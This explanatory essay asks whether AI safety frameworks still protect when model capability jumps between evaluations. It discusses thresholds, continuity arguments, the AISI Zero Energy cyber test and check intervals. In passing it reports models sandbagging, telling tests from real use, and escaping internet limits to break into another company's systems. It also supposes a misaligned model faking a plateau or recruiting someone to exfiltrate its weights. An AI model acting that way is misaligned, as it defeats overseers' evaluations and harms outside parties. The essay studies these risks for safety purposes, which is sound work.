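# AI safety measures that still work after a sudden jump in capability

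## How AI safety measures depend on checking what a model can do

AI safety measures are the tests, rules and technical safeguards that developers and governments use to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Leading AI companies choose many of their safeguards by testing what a model can do and matching the level of protection to the results. That makes sense as long as the model changes little between tests. If it becomes far more capable before the next test, the company is still relying on safeguards it chose for a weaker model.

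The concern is greatest for frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A model has general capability if it can handle many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and operating a computer.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train such a model in stages. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. In pre-training, the stage that uses the most computing power, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised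 chips. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Each round changes the weights again, and developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied.

The finished weights are effectively the model, since whoever holds a copy can run it. But engineers don't write the weights by hand, and no one can yet tell from inspecting them what the model will be able to do. Models sometimes gain abilities during training that the developer did not predict, even with full information about the training set-up, so the developer has to test the model on tasks to find out what it can do. Its abilities can also change after training ends, because a developer can connect the same weights to new tools, add software that helps the model plan, or let it use more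 computing power on each problem.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company statement of November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model, increasingly for AI research and engineering, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). This period usually lasts weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it. The outside evaluator METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before release, though OpenAI's own testing may have started earlier. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on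 7 April, but gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

A model can do damage while it is still in internal use, so a test timed for public release can come too late. The model often has access to the company's code, training infrastructure and security controls, and sometimes to model weights. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal use as upstream of release, since what a company does with its models in-house determines which products exist later and when. In at least one serious case, described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another company.

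### Tests, thresholds and safety frameworks

An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Dangerous capability evaluations matter most here. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind runs them. Researchers first work out how someone could plausibly cause severe harm with the model's help. They then assemble tasks that stand in for the abilities this would require, and test whether the model can score highly on them. Other evaluations rely on human participants. An uplift study compares how well people perform a task with and without the model. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for ways to make the model or its safeguards fail. Any occasion on which people measure what the model can do in one of these ways counts as a check.

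To interpret a model's test scores, developers need a capability threshold, the level of ability at which serious harm becomes plausible enough to call for more protection. They try to tie each threshold to a result they can measure. They set out the thresholds in a safety framework, a document that explains how the company will assess its most advanced models and respond to the results. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. These frameworks centre on conditional promises. For example, a company might promise to tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use biological weapons.

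These pieces form a loop. The developer measures the model and compares the result with the threshold. If the score is below the threshold, work continues under the existing safeguards, and the low score is the argument for safety. Shah and colleagues call this an "inability" safety case, where a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. If the score reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, has a red team attack them, and continues only once it judges that the safeguards hold. The developer then trains or modifies the model further and measures it again at some later point.

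OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes a recent case in which checking a model's capabilities led to stronger safeguards. The company had earlier judged that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold because, given suitable tools and access, the model could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, largely on its own and even where defences were strong. OpenAI had time between its first warning and this conclusion, which triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards.

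Some frameworks try to guarantee that time by building in a margin. The company sets an alert level below the danger threshold so that it can start preparing before the model becomes dangerous. Whether the margin is large enough depends on how fast the model improves, how often the company checks it, and how long safeguards take to build. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100, and the company starts work on new safeguards once a check shows 80 or more. The model gains 5 points a month, checks come every two months, and safeguards take a month to build. In the worst case, the model scores 79 at one check and 89 at the next, and the safeguards are ready when it reaches 94. If the model instead gains 25 points between those two checks, it goes from 79 to 104. The company then gets its first alert when the model is already past the danger level, and the safeguards still take a month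 to build.

So the margin protects only if growth between checks stays small compared with the margin. Shah and colleagues say they rely on something like this. Their assumption, which they call approximate continuity, is roughly that general capability will not make large jumps relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort. Progress could still be fast in calendar time under this assumption. They find it plausible that AI systems doing research will speed it up drastically, leaving very little time to notice and react to problems, and they suggest that AI may then have to take on more of the safety work. Whether AI could do so fast enough is an open question, and until it does, people will need days or weeks for work that the loop cannot skip.

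### What nobody knows between two checks

Every step of the loop takes time. Good tests are slow to prepare and run. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that outside evaluators who get three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build the software needed to bring out the model's full ability, or repeat failed tests. They may therefore miss an ability that a tester with more time would have found. After the tests, somebody has to interpret the results and decide what to do, and engineers have to build whatever safeguards the decision calls for. Even a demanding standard allows some delay. Delaney and colleagues recommend that a developer send regulators a full new safety case within 14 days of a change that seriously undermines the old one, with quarterly reports as a backstop.

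Internal models also change quickly between checks, through short-lived variants and experimental alterations. Delaney and colleagues warn that seemingly minor changes can add up to a notably riskier system. A check covers one version of a model, with one set of tools, over a few days or weeks. For every later version, the developer has to rely on inference from the last score and whatever its staff happen to notice as they work. A programmer who uses a model every day will probably notice if it gets much better at programming, but has no reason to ask it for help with a pathogen, and so could easily miss a new ability in that field.

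The last score may also have understated the model's ability. Testers who see a model do something dangerous know that it can, but if they don't see it, the model may lack the ability or they may have failed to bring it out. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that researchers have observed models in experiments performing below their true ability, a pattern known as sandbagging. Pre-release test results also predict real-world behaviour poorly. Any inference from the last score therefore starts from an uncertain estimate, and every change to the model adds to the uncertainty.

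Regulators know even less than the companies do, because they cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how a company uses them. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, since oversight requires this information and only oversight could compel companies to disclose it.

Testing a model whenever it changes in some important way works only if somebody first notices the change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this objection to a developer's promise to evaluate a model at its first external release or when it shows meaningful new capabilities. By the time anyone notices a jump, it may be larger than the safeguards can handle.

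A better remedy is to check models closer to the moment when new abilities appear. Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies continuously, with access like that of employees, so that they can follow changes as they happen. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Both proposals would still be forms of measure-and-respond, because someone would have to recognise the danger, persuade the company to act, and put a safeguard in place while the more capable model already exists.

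### Misuse and misalignment

What a safeguard has to do during that time depends on where the danger comes from. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A criminal who gets a model to help attack a power grid is misusing it. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Their example is a model that gives confident answers that withstand human scrutiny but that it has learned are wrong. They use "knowingly" in a wide sense that also covers a bias learned in training. Alignment is a model's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions and values.

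Delaney and colleagues offer a useful way to distinguish the two dangers. They ask whether a malicious employee or a misbehaving model has the means, motive, and opportunity to do harm. A low score on a dangerous capability test is evidence that a model lacks the means. This is reassuring about both dangers, which explains much of the test's appeal, but such evidence is also the most likely to weaken as models improve, and a large enough rise in capability could overturn it all at once. The remaining protections would be those that act on motive or opportunity, and these can work against one danger while failing against the other.

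Vetting users can keep a dangerous ability away from criminals even after the model has grown much stronger, but it does nothing about a misaligned model that the company's own engineers have connected to their code and computing clusters. If training has instead given the model good intentions that last through a great increase in ability, the company has little to fear from the model itself. However, a thief who copies the weights can train out the good behaviour and keep the ability. The two dangers can also combine if a misaligned model recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights.

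A safety measure therefore has to be judged separately against each danger. The hard case for both dangers is a capability jump, a rise between two checks that is much larger than the earlier trend led people to expect. After a jump, the old test result no longer describes the model, and no one has yet had a reason to respond. The question is which protections still hold if the model changes greatly between checks.

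## What a sudden jump in capability is, and whether AI has had one

Whether a rise in capability counts as sudden depends on what it is compared with. Some researchers compare it with the time it took, some with the computing power and research that went into the model, and some with the result of the last evaluation. People who seem to disagree about jumps are sometimes just using different comparisons.

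### Calendar time, inputs and the last check

A jump in calendar time is a rise in capability that takes far less time than earlier rises of the same size. A jump relative to inputs is a rise much larger than the added computing power, data and research effort would normally produce. The kind of jump that defeats the measure-and-respond loop is a rise since the last check that is much larger than the earlier trend led people to expect.

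An invented example shows how these can differ. A company scores its models every 60 days on a scale where 100 marks the danger level, and each doubling of its research effort adds 20 points. For years the effort has doubled annually, so the score has risen by about 3 points between checks. A check on day 0 gives a score of 60. The company then hands much of its research to its own AI systems, and its effort begins to double every 15 days.

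| | Day 0 | Day 15 | Day 30 | Day 45 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort (day 0 = 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Actual score | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Score on the earlier trend | 60 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 63 |

The company makes four years' progress in two months. Its staff expect a score of about 63 at the next check and find 140. Progress relative to inputs hasn't changed, though, because each doubling of effort still adds 20 points. Someone who plotted the score against the number of doublings would see a straight line and could truthfully call the progress smooth.

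A new training method that added 80 points with no extra effort would also be a jump relative to inputs. A jump since the last check may not need new training. Shah and colleagues point out that many academic studies hold the software around a model fixed and vary only the model's size, which could hide larger jumps that come from better ways of drawing out the model's abilities. Developers choose when to introduce these techniques, but users can discover them too. If such a technique works through ordinary access to a model already on the market, many people could suddenly have capabilities that no safety test covered, and nobody would have scheduled a new check, since the weights had not changed.

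### Steep curves and true steps

*Continuity Assumptions*, a 2022 essay on AI alignment, also distinguishes a very steep curve from a true step. An example of a true step is the Heaviside step function, which is zero up to some point and one after it, with no values in between. A steep curve can look identical from a distance, but it passes through every value on the way up.

In AI, the intermediate values on a steep curve would be actual models, such as one that has begun to deceive people but does it badly. Researchers could catch that model deceiving, try remedies on it and show it to sceptics. The essay describes a hypothetical developer who keeps testing a model on "tripwire" tasks for deception during training. On a steep curve, the scores start to climb before the model is good at deceiving, so the developer can slow or halt training. With a true step, the scores don't rise until the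 model is already a skilled deceiver.

Several readers doubted in the comments that the distinction matters in practice. One imagined a system whose training takes it from a preschooler's level to superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's) in 24 hours. Its capability would rise continuously, but nobody would have time to learn anything from the intermediate models. The essay's author replied that a developer controls the training and can stop it, if some fast form of oversight is running. Others answered that a misaligned model might fake a plateau in its capability, and that competition could rule out a pause even if the climb took a year or two. Another reader drew the line where change happens faster than people can observe, decide and act.

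That last answer seems right for safeguards that depend on checks. The company in the example has many in-between models, including one that scores 80 on day 15, but they give no warning because nobody tests them.

In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025), Filan put a similar problem to Albanie, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's safety plan. Albanie answered that checks would have to become more frequent as progress sped up. Filan imagined milestones arriving every three days and then every day and a half, and asked whether AI systems would end up devising much of the protection. Albanie agreed that they would, but said progress would have to stop if the company could not become confident in that arrangement. When progress is fast, the plan therefore depends on checks that are quick enough to show when to stop and on the company's willingness to stop.

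### Google DeepMind's case for approximate continuity

Shah and colleagues expect few true steps when capability is plotted against inputs. They assume approximate continuity, meaning that there will be no large jumps and that general capability will scale fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. The invented company meets this assumption on all 60 days.

Under this assumption, a developer doesn't have to prepare for every conceivable model. It can extend current trends a few steps ahead and build protection against the abilities it expects, for example by making its test environment more secure before models can copy their own weights out of it. The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margin has to be, and with no predictability at all, adequate protection would cost too much. Shah and colleagues also rely on users to discover abilities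 the company missed, though this can't help while a model is only used internally.

They can tolerate some surprises, on three conditions:

- The surprise is not too large: a model does not go in one step from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably.
- Surprises are not too frequent, so that a developer can afford to deal with each one.
- The surprise is not too general: it affects one narrow ability, and the model's other weaknesses still stop it from completing a dangerous task in the real world.

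The condition on size rests on the idea that severe harm requires complex plans, which an unreliable model would fail to carry out. This is more convincing when a plan has only one chance of success than when an attacker can keep retrying. A criminal whose model breaks into one network in ten can attack ten networks. A narrow surprise can also be serious, because a model may already have every ability an attack requires except the one it gains.

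Four claims support the assumption. The first is that large jumps are rare in any field where many people are working hard on the same goal. Their work divides into many smaller problems. If all of these need solving, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the solutions can replace one another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and that sum fluctuates less than the individual contributions do. Grace and colleagues (2021) searched the history of technology for exceptions and found several in which some measure jumped by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. But they had searched very widely, and Shah and colleagues think such jumps are rare. They acknowledge that the argument would not cover a radically different approach to building AI.

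The second claim is that broad measures of capability have so far risen smoothly with scale. Owen (2024) found that average scores on large collections of tasks were predictable to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model. Both results concern averages across tasks. Also, if a company starts preparing at 80 for a danger level of 100, an error of 20 points would leave it no margin.

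The third claim is that sudden gains on single tasks are uncommon and seldom take a model from guesswork to mastery. The fourth is that nobody has given a strong reason to expect future AI to behave differently. Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most persuasive of the reasons offered. For example, once a model's reasoning becomes coherent enough, it might gain several new abilities at once. They cite a precedent in chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, because it begins to help only once the model is large enough. But average performance with this technique improves smoothly as models grow, and other technologies have thresholds too without progressing in jumps. They therefore expect crossing such thresholds to matter little, though they concede that no theory rules out sudden gains.

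### The dispute over emergent abilities

The claim about single tasks comes from a dispute that ran from 2022 to 2024. Wei and colleagues (2022) described "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that no one could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Scores on such a task stay close to chance across many model sizes and then rise sharply.

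Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the scoring produced most of these leaps. Many of the tasks gave credit only for an exactly correct answer. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, all of which must be right, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 50%, the model gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries. At 80% it succeeds 11% of the time, at 95% about 60%, and at 99% about 90%. The skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long while and then rises sharply. When the researchers switched to measures that gave partial credit, progress looked smoother and easier to predict.

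Ruan and colleagues (2024) added that some of the original graphs plotted only five models across an enormous range of computing power, which can make even gradual improvement look sudden. Their method predicted abilities that had been considered emergent.

Shah and colleagues searched this literature and found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to more than 90% correct. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a task that researchers had picked because language models did badly on it. In both cases, training used roughly ten or more times as much computing power as before, and increases that large are rare for new models. They acknowledge that the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters, and that it may not be possible to predict it from a smoother measure. They add that researchers may have picked the smooth measure only after seeing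 the jump, which would make it little use as a warning.

### Yudkowsky's case for sudden gains

Long before these experiments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that AI could make very rapid gains. In 2008 he named five factors that could produce them. In a cascade, one advance opens the way to the next. In a cycle, the output of a process feeds back into it. An insight is a single idea that solves many problems together. In recursion, an AI improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. The fifth factor was unknown unknowns.

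Recursion, usually called recursive self-improvement, has had the most influence on later debate. It is a repeating loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to slow to a halt or to accelerate out of control, because a moderate pace would need a very particular balance of diminishing returns. He also saw a hint of a threshold in human evolution, since people can do so much more than chimpanzees with mostly the same DNA.

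Shah and colleagues accept that all five factors will play a part and that feedback could speed up progress drastically. But they argue that the speed-up would come from a surge in research effort, which is itself an input, so the assumption of approximate continuity would still hold. This is a good defence of the assumption, but capability could still rise a lot before the next check if that check is weeks away.

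They set out the feedback loop using a standard model from the economics of growth. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and c for a fixed stock of chips. If AI systems do all the research, the research effort is c times A, and efficiency grows at the rate

dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

where θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each improvement brings on the next one faster, and in the model growth runs off to infinity within a finite time. The curve has no step in it until then; it just keeps getting steeper. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows.

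The outcome therefore depends on the ratio of λ to β. Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated it at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, which suggests a slowdown but doesn't rule out acceleration. In four other areas of software, where the data were poorer, their middle estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model also leaves out the need for costly experiments, which makes it overestimate growth, and any increase in the number of chips, which makes it underestimate growth. It shows that a runaway is possible but provides little evidence of how likely one is.

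Yudkowsky's view also allows for smooth graphs. According to a comment under *Continuity Assumptions*, he and his colleague Nate Soares expect that people will be able to draw some smooth curves through AI progress afterwards. But they don't expect those curves to be the ones with the greatest practical impact, or believe that anyone can pick them out beforehand. The two camps' views on how hard it is to pick the right curve in advance are closer than their conclusions suggest.

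### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, published a result that is a strong candidate for a recent jump. AISI had built a new cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into by itself. The range, called Zero Energy, imitated the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges included a deliberate weak route for models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no such route, and its design had gone through a security review.

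AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a cyber test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The five-hour figure in the title is approximate and comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

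The people who built the range had spent five months on it and had expected it to hold for much longer, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote. Sol had come out only in July, so for AISI, at least, the result is a jump since the last check. But a rise that surprises an outside tester may be one that the developer has been watching for months. In August, when Sol's cyber rating was only "High", OpenAI already thought that Astra might be "Critical". One way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal, and AISI thinks its results support the rating.

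Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the caveats. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so the result doesn't describe what the public can do with them. That is the right set-up for measuring capability, since safeguards would hide what a model can do. No security team was watching the network and responding, so the test didn't measure whether either model could have avoided detection. The range was also smaller than most corporate networks. A configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though no login details, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The error made the network easier to break than a sealed one, but it doesn't obviously explain why Sol failed and the others succeeded.

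The size of the jump is also uncertain. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions, and it can't put a number on how much harder Zero Energy is than the earlier ranges. The results also don't include figures for the computing power and research that OpenAI put into each model, so they can't show whether capability jumped relative to those inputs.

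### How much of the leap comes from the scoring

A test of whether a network is compromised has only two outcomes, so it can exaggerate a change in the same way as the exact-answer tasks did. Irregular, a company that tests models on attack tasks, gave the same two generations a more finely graded test. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on 226 challenges, sorted in advance by expected difficulty, that involve real software and devices with no planted weaknesses.

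| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Solved, out of 226 | 34 | 86 |

GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol, a large gain for one generation. But Sol could already solve a number of them, and Astra still failed at most of the medium and hard ones. On a separate set of longer attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Evasion, which live defenders would have tested, barely changed, from 51% to 52%. Irregular adds that the successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. The rise in these scores was steep, but less abrupt than the jump Zero Energy showed.

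Sol did about equally well on challenges that people had graded easy, medium and hard, so the grades did not match how difficult the challenges were for the model. A forecast that assumed it would solve the easy ones first would have been wrong.

Sol could have been fairly competent and still have scored zero because of how the test was scored. Suppose that breaking into the network takes 20 equally hard steps in a row, and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete the whole attack in about 1% of its attempts. If it tried a dozen times, it would most likely fail every time.

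The same arithmetic shows that scoring can't explain the whole change. A model would be unlikely to succeed twelve times out of twelve unless its true success rate were at least about 78%. For that, it would have to get each of the 20 steps right nearly 99% of the time, so failures per step would have fallen from one in five to about one in eighty. These figures are only illustrative, because real models can retry a failed step, but going from never succeeding to always succeeding still requires some large improvement. That improvement may have been in one skill. AISI says that both Astra models carried out original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, and that it had not seen this on its ranges before. If Zero Energy could be solved only in that way, this one new ability would have been enough.

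This makes Zero Energy an awkward case for the condition that surprises be not too large, since models went from complete failure to reliable success on this task within a generation. Defenders of approximate continuity can fairly answer that it is one task and that broader tests show more gradual progress. But a company under attack cares about whether the attack fully succeeds, as does an AI developer protecting its model weights from theft. Graded tests give better warning, provided someone runs them often enough and can work out which partial score precedes a complete break-in.

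### What the growth rates can and can't predict

Before Zero Energy, AISI had been tracking cyber capability with a more gradual measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the estimated time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, using an 80% success rate. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a new trend.

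METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months on a broader set of mostly software tasks. The figure isn't a direct continuation of AISI's series, because it uses different tasks and a 50% success rate, but it also indicates very fast growth.

None of these rates by itself amounts to a jump between checks. In two months, the time horizon grows by 19% if it doubles every 8 months, 34% if it doubles every 4.7 months, and 47% if it doubles every 3.6 months. A developer that knows the rate can allow for this growth, but if the rate changes, the error in its plan compounds. A developer that assumes a doubling time of 8 months would plan for the horizon to grow a little under threefold in a year. The horizon would instead grow nearly sixfold if the doubling time were 4.7 months, and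 tenfold if it were 3.6 months. AISI has had to revise its forecasts upwards repeatedly in 2026, so a safety margin that looked generous under last year's trend may be far too small.

The measure is also least informative about the strongest models. AISI's longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI had capped the amount of text the model could process on each task to keep results comparable across models. Without the cap, the success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. When a model is already at the top of the scale, a slightly better successor and a vastly better one would get the same score.

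AISI also found that a capability jump can happen without a new product. It had tested one version of Mythos Preview before release and later received a newer one with the same name. The newer version completed both of AISI's older cyber ranges, including one that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

By contrast, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI was writing most of the company's production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and greater organisational investment. By that account, Argon's score was high for its date but in line with its inputs, which approximate continuity allows.

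The steady index is evidence that a runaway had not begun by October. It is much weaker evidence about what will happen once AI does most of the research, because in October people were still steering or contributing to about 88% of code changes. That may be changing. The News International (November 2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind leader, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. If that help grows quickly enough, capability could stay in line with research effort and still pass a dangerous level between two checks.

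## What it takes for a safety measure to survive a jump

A company that can't rule out such a rise needs some protection that holds until the next check. A safety measure survives a jump if it meets three conditions:

- It is in force before the jump.
- It works without anyone noticing the jump.
- It is strong enough for the more capable model.

A gradualist measure protects only if capability grows slowly enough for people to detect the growth and respond. It is like sandbags, which help only if someone sees the storm coming and has time to lay them. A measure that doesn't depend on gradual growth is more like a sea wall, which needs no forecast but still fails if the water rises above it.

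### How strong is strong enough?

Whether a safeguard survives a jump depends partly on its strength, which people often overlook when they call a safeguard robust because it is always on and doesn't wait for a human decision. For example, a filter that screens a model's answers might let through one dangerous answer in 10,000. This leak is harmless while the model knows too little to help with a weapon. After a jump, somebody who automates 10,000 requests for that help can expect about one working answer to get through. Nobody has a reason to check the filter, because it runs as it did before.

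Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers two levels of capability. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain a set of protections that includes such filters. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses. At that higher level, it also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past the filters reliably or do serious damage with stolen weights. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. If a model jumped from the lower level to the higher one, the filters would still be running, but they might fall short of the recommended standard.

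In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Yudkowsky proposed a test in which designers imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If it would then cause a disaster, he wanted them to treat that as a bug, however unlikely the AI was to gain such power. He argued that if NASA found that a rocket's engines would explode whenever four planets aligned, its engineers would fix the code even if the next alignment were a century away. He objected in particular to designs in which programmers watch for unexpected gains in capability and press a pause button, because these assume that the programmers will have time to react. He preferred an AI that detects its own unapproved gains and pauses until people have examined them. That would remove the delay of waiting for programmers to react, but the AI would still have to recognise the gain and stop.

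A useful claim about a safety measure's strength specifies the level of ability it can withstand, for example that a filter holds even if the model can design a new pathogen. No lock or filter could hold against an omnipotent attacker. Yudkowsky treated physical barriers as a second line of defence that has to work only against realistic amounts of power, and Shah and colleagues likewise plan only a few steps ahead.

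It is hard to know which level to name because testers can fail to bring out a model's full ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an evaluation in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could retry. A company that had matched its defences to the 5% result would have badly underestimated the model.

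### The 60-day case

Suppose a company tests its model for dangerous abilities every 60 days. On day 0 it finds none in the newest version, keeps its existing safeguards and continues training. On day 30, post-training produces a version that can find unknown security holes and exploit them without help. Nobody was aiming for that ability. The staff notice only that the new version is a better programmer, and they put it to work on the company's code and computing clusters the same day.

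The next check starts on day 60. Testing the model and interpreting the results take a week, so the company's leaders learn of the danger on day 67. If they take the new version out of use immediately, it has run for 37 days under safeguards that the company chose for a weaker model. If they keep using it while engineers spend 30 days building better safeguards, it runs under the old ones for 67 days in total.

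During that time, a thief who copies the weights gets a powerful hacking tool, and the company can't undo the theft on day 67. A dishonest employee can have the model attack another company. A misaligned model can use its new ability with the access it already has.

For a company that stops using the model as soon as it knows, the period of danger is the wait until the next check plus the time needed to test and decide. If the new ability is equally likely to appear on any day, the average wait is half the interval between checks. With a week for testing, this gives:

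| Days between checks | Average period of danger | Longest period of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 97 days | 187 days |
| 60 | 37 days | 67 days |
| 14 | 14 days | 21 days |

Checking more often helps a great deal, but it can't shorten the period to less than the week that testing takes, and rushed tests miss more. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its evaluation interval from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed, lower-quality attempts to bring out a model's abilities.

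Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models it has already analysed in public. In the 60-day case, Anthropic would make that determination on day 67, so the analysis could appear as late as day 97. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy think tank GovAI, notes that the regular reports, too, cover internal models only when Anthropic judges them significantly riskier than its public ones. A rule less open to judgement requires the reports to include any internal model that the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. These deadlines apply to publishing, and Anthropic may test its models much more often.

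### How gradualist measures fail in the 60-day case

Safeguards that depend on a test result fail most clearly, because there is no new result until after day 60. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" level, and during development only for models at the higher "Critical" level. In both cases, someone first had to establish that the model had reached that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

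Companies hope to get an earlier warning from precursor abilities, weaker skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. For example, a model might learn to break into practice networks with planted flaws before it can break into real ones. Like the alert levels in some frameworks, precursor abilities give warning only if the company checks the model after the weaker skill appears and before the dangerous one does.

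Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can go wrong. The gap may be narrower than expected, so that the model passes through it between checks. Or there may be no gap, because a single improvement brings both abilities at once. For example, better long-range planning could turn a model that fails at practice networks into one that succeeds at real ones. More frequent checks would solve the first problem. If there is no gap, they would reveal the dangerous ability sooner but still give no advance warning.

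Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to measure such a gap. Its first policy called for tests with a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capability was then improving fairly smoothly with scale. That may have been a fair judgement in 2024, but it depends on growth staying smooth, and the buffer is meant to protect against sudden jumps.

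Even after a test detects a dangerous capability, the company may not have its safeguards ready. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published policies of twelve companies and found that the companies tend to promise to develop protections rather than specify them in advance. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so a jump in an area that nobody tests could go unnoticed through several checks. The scores are based only on published policies, and a company may do more in practice.

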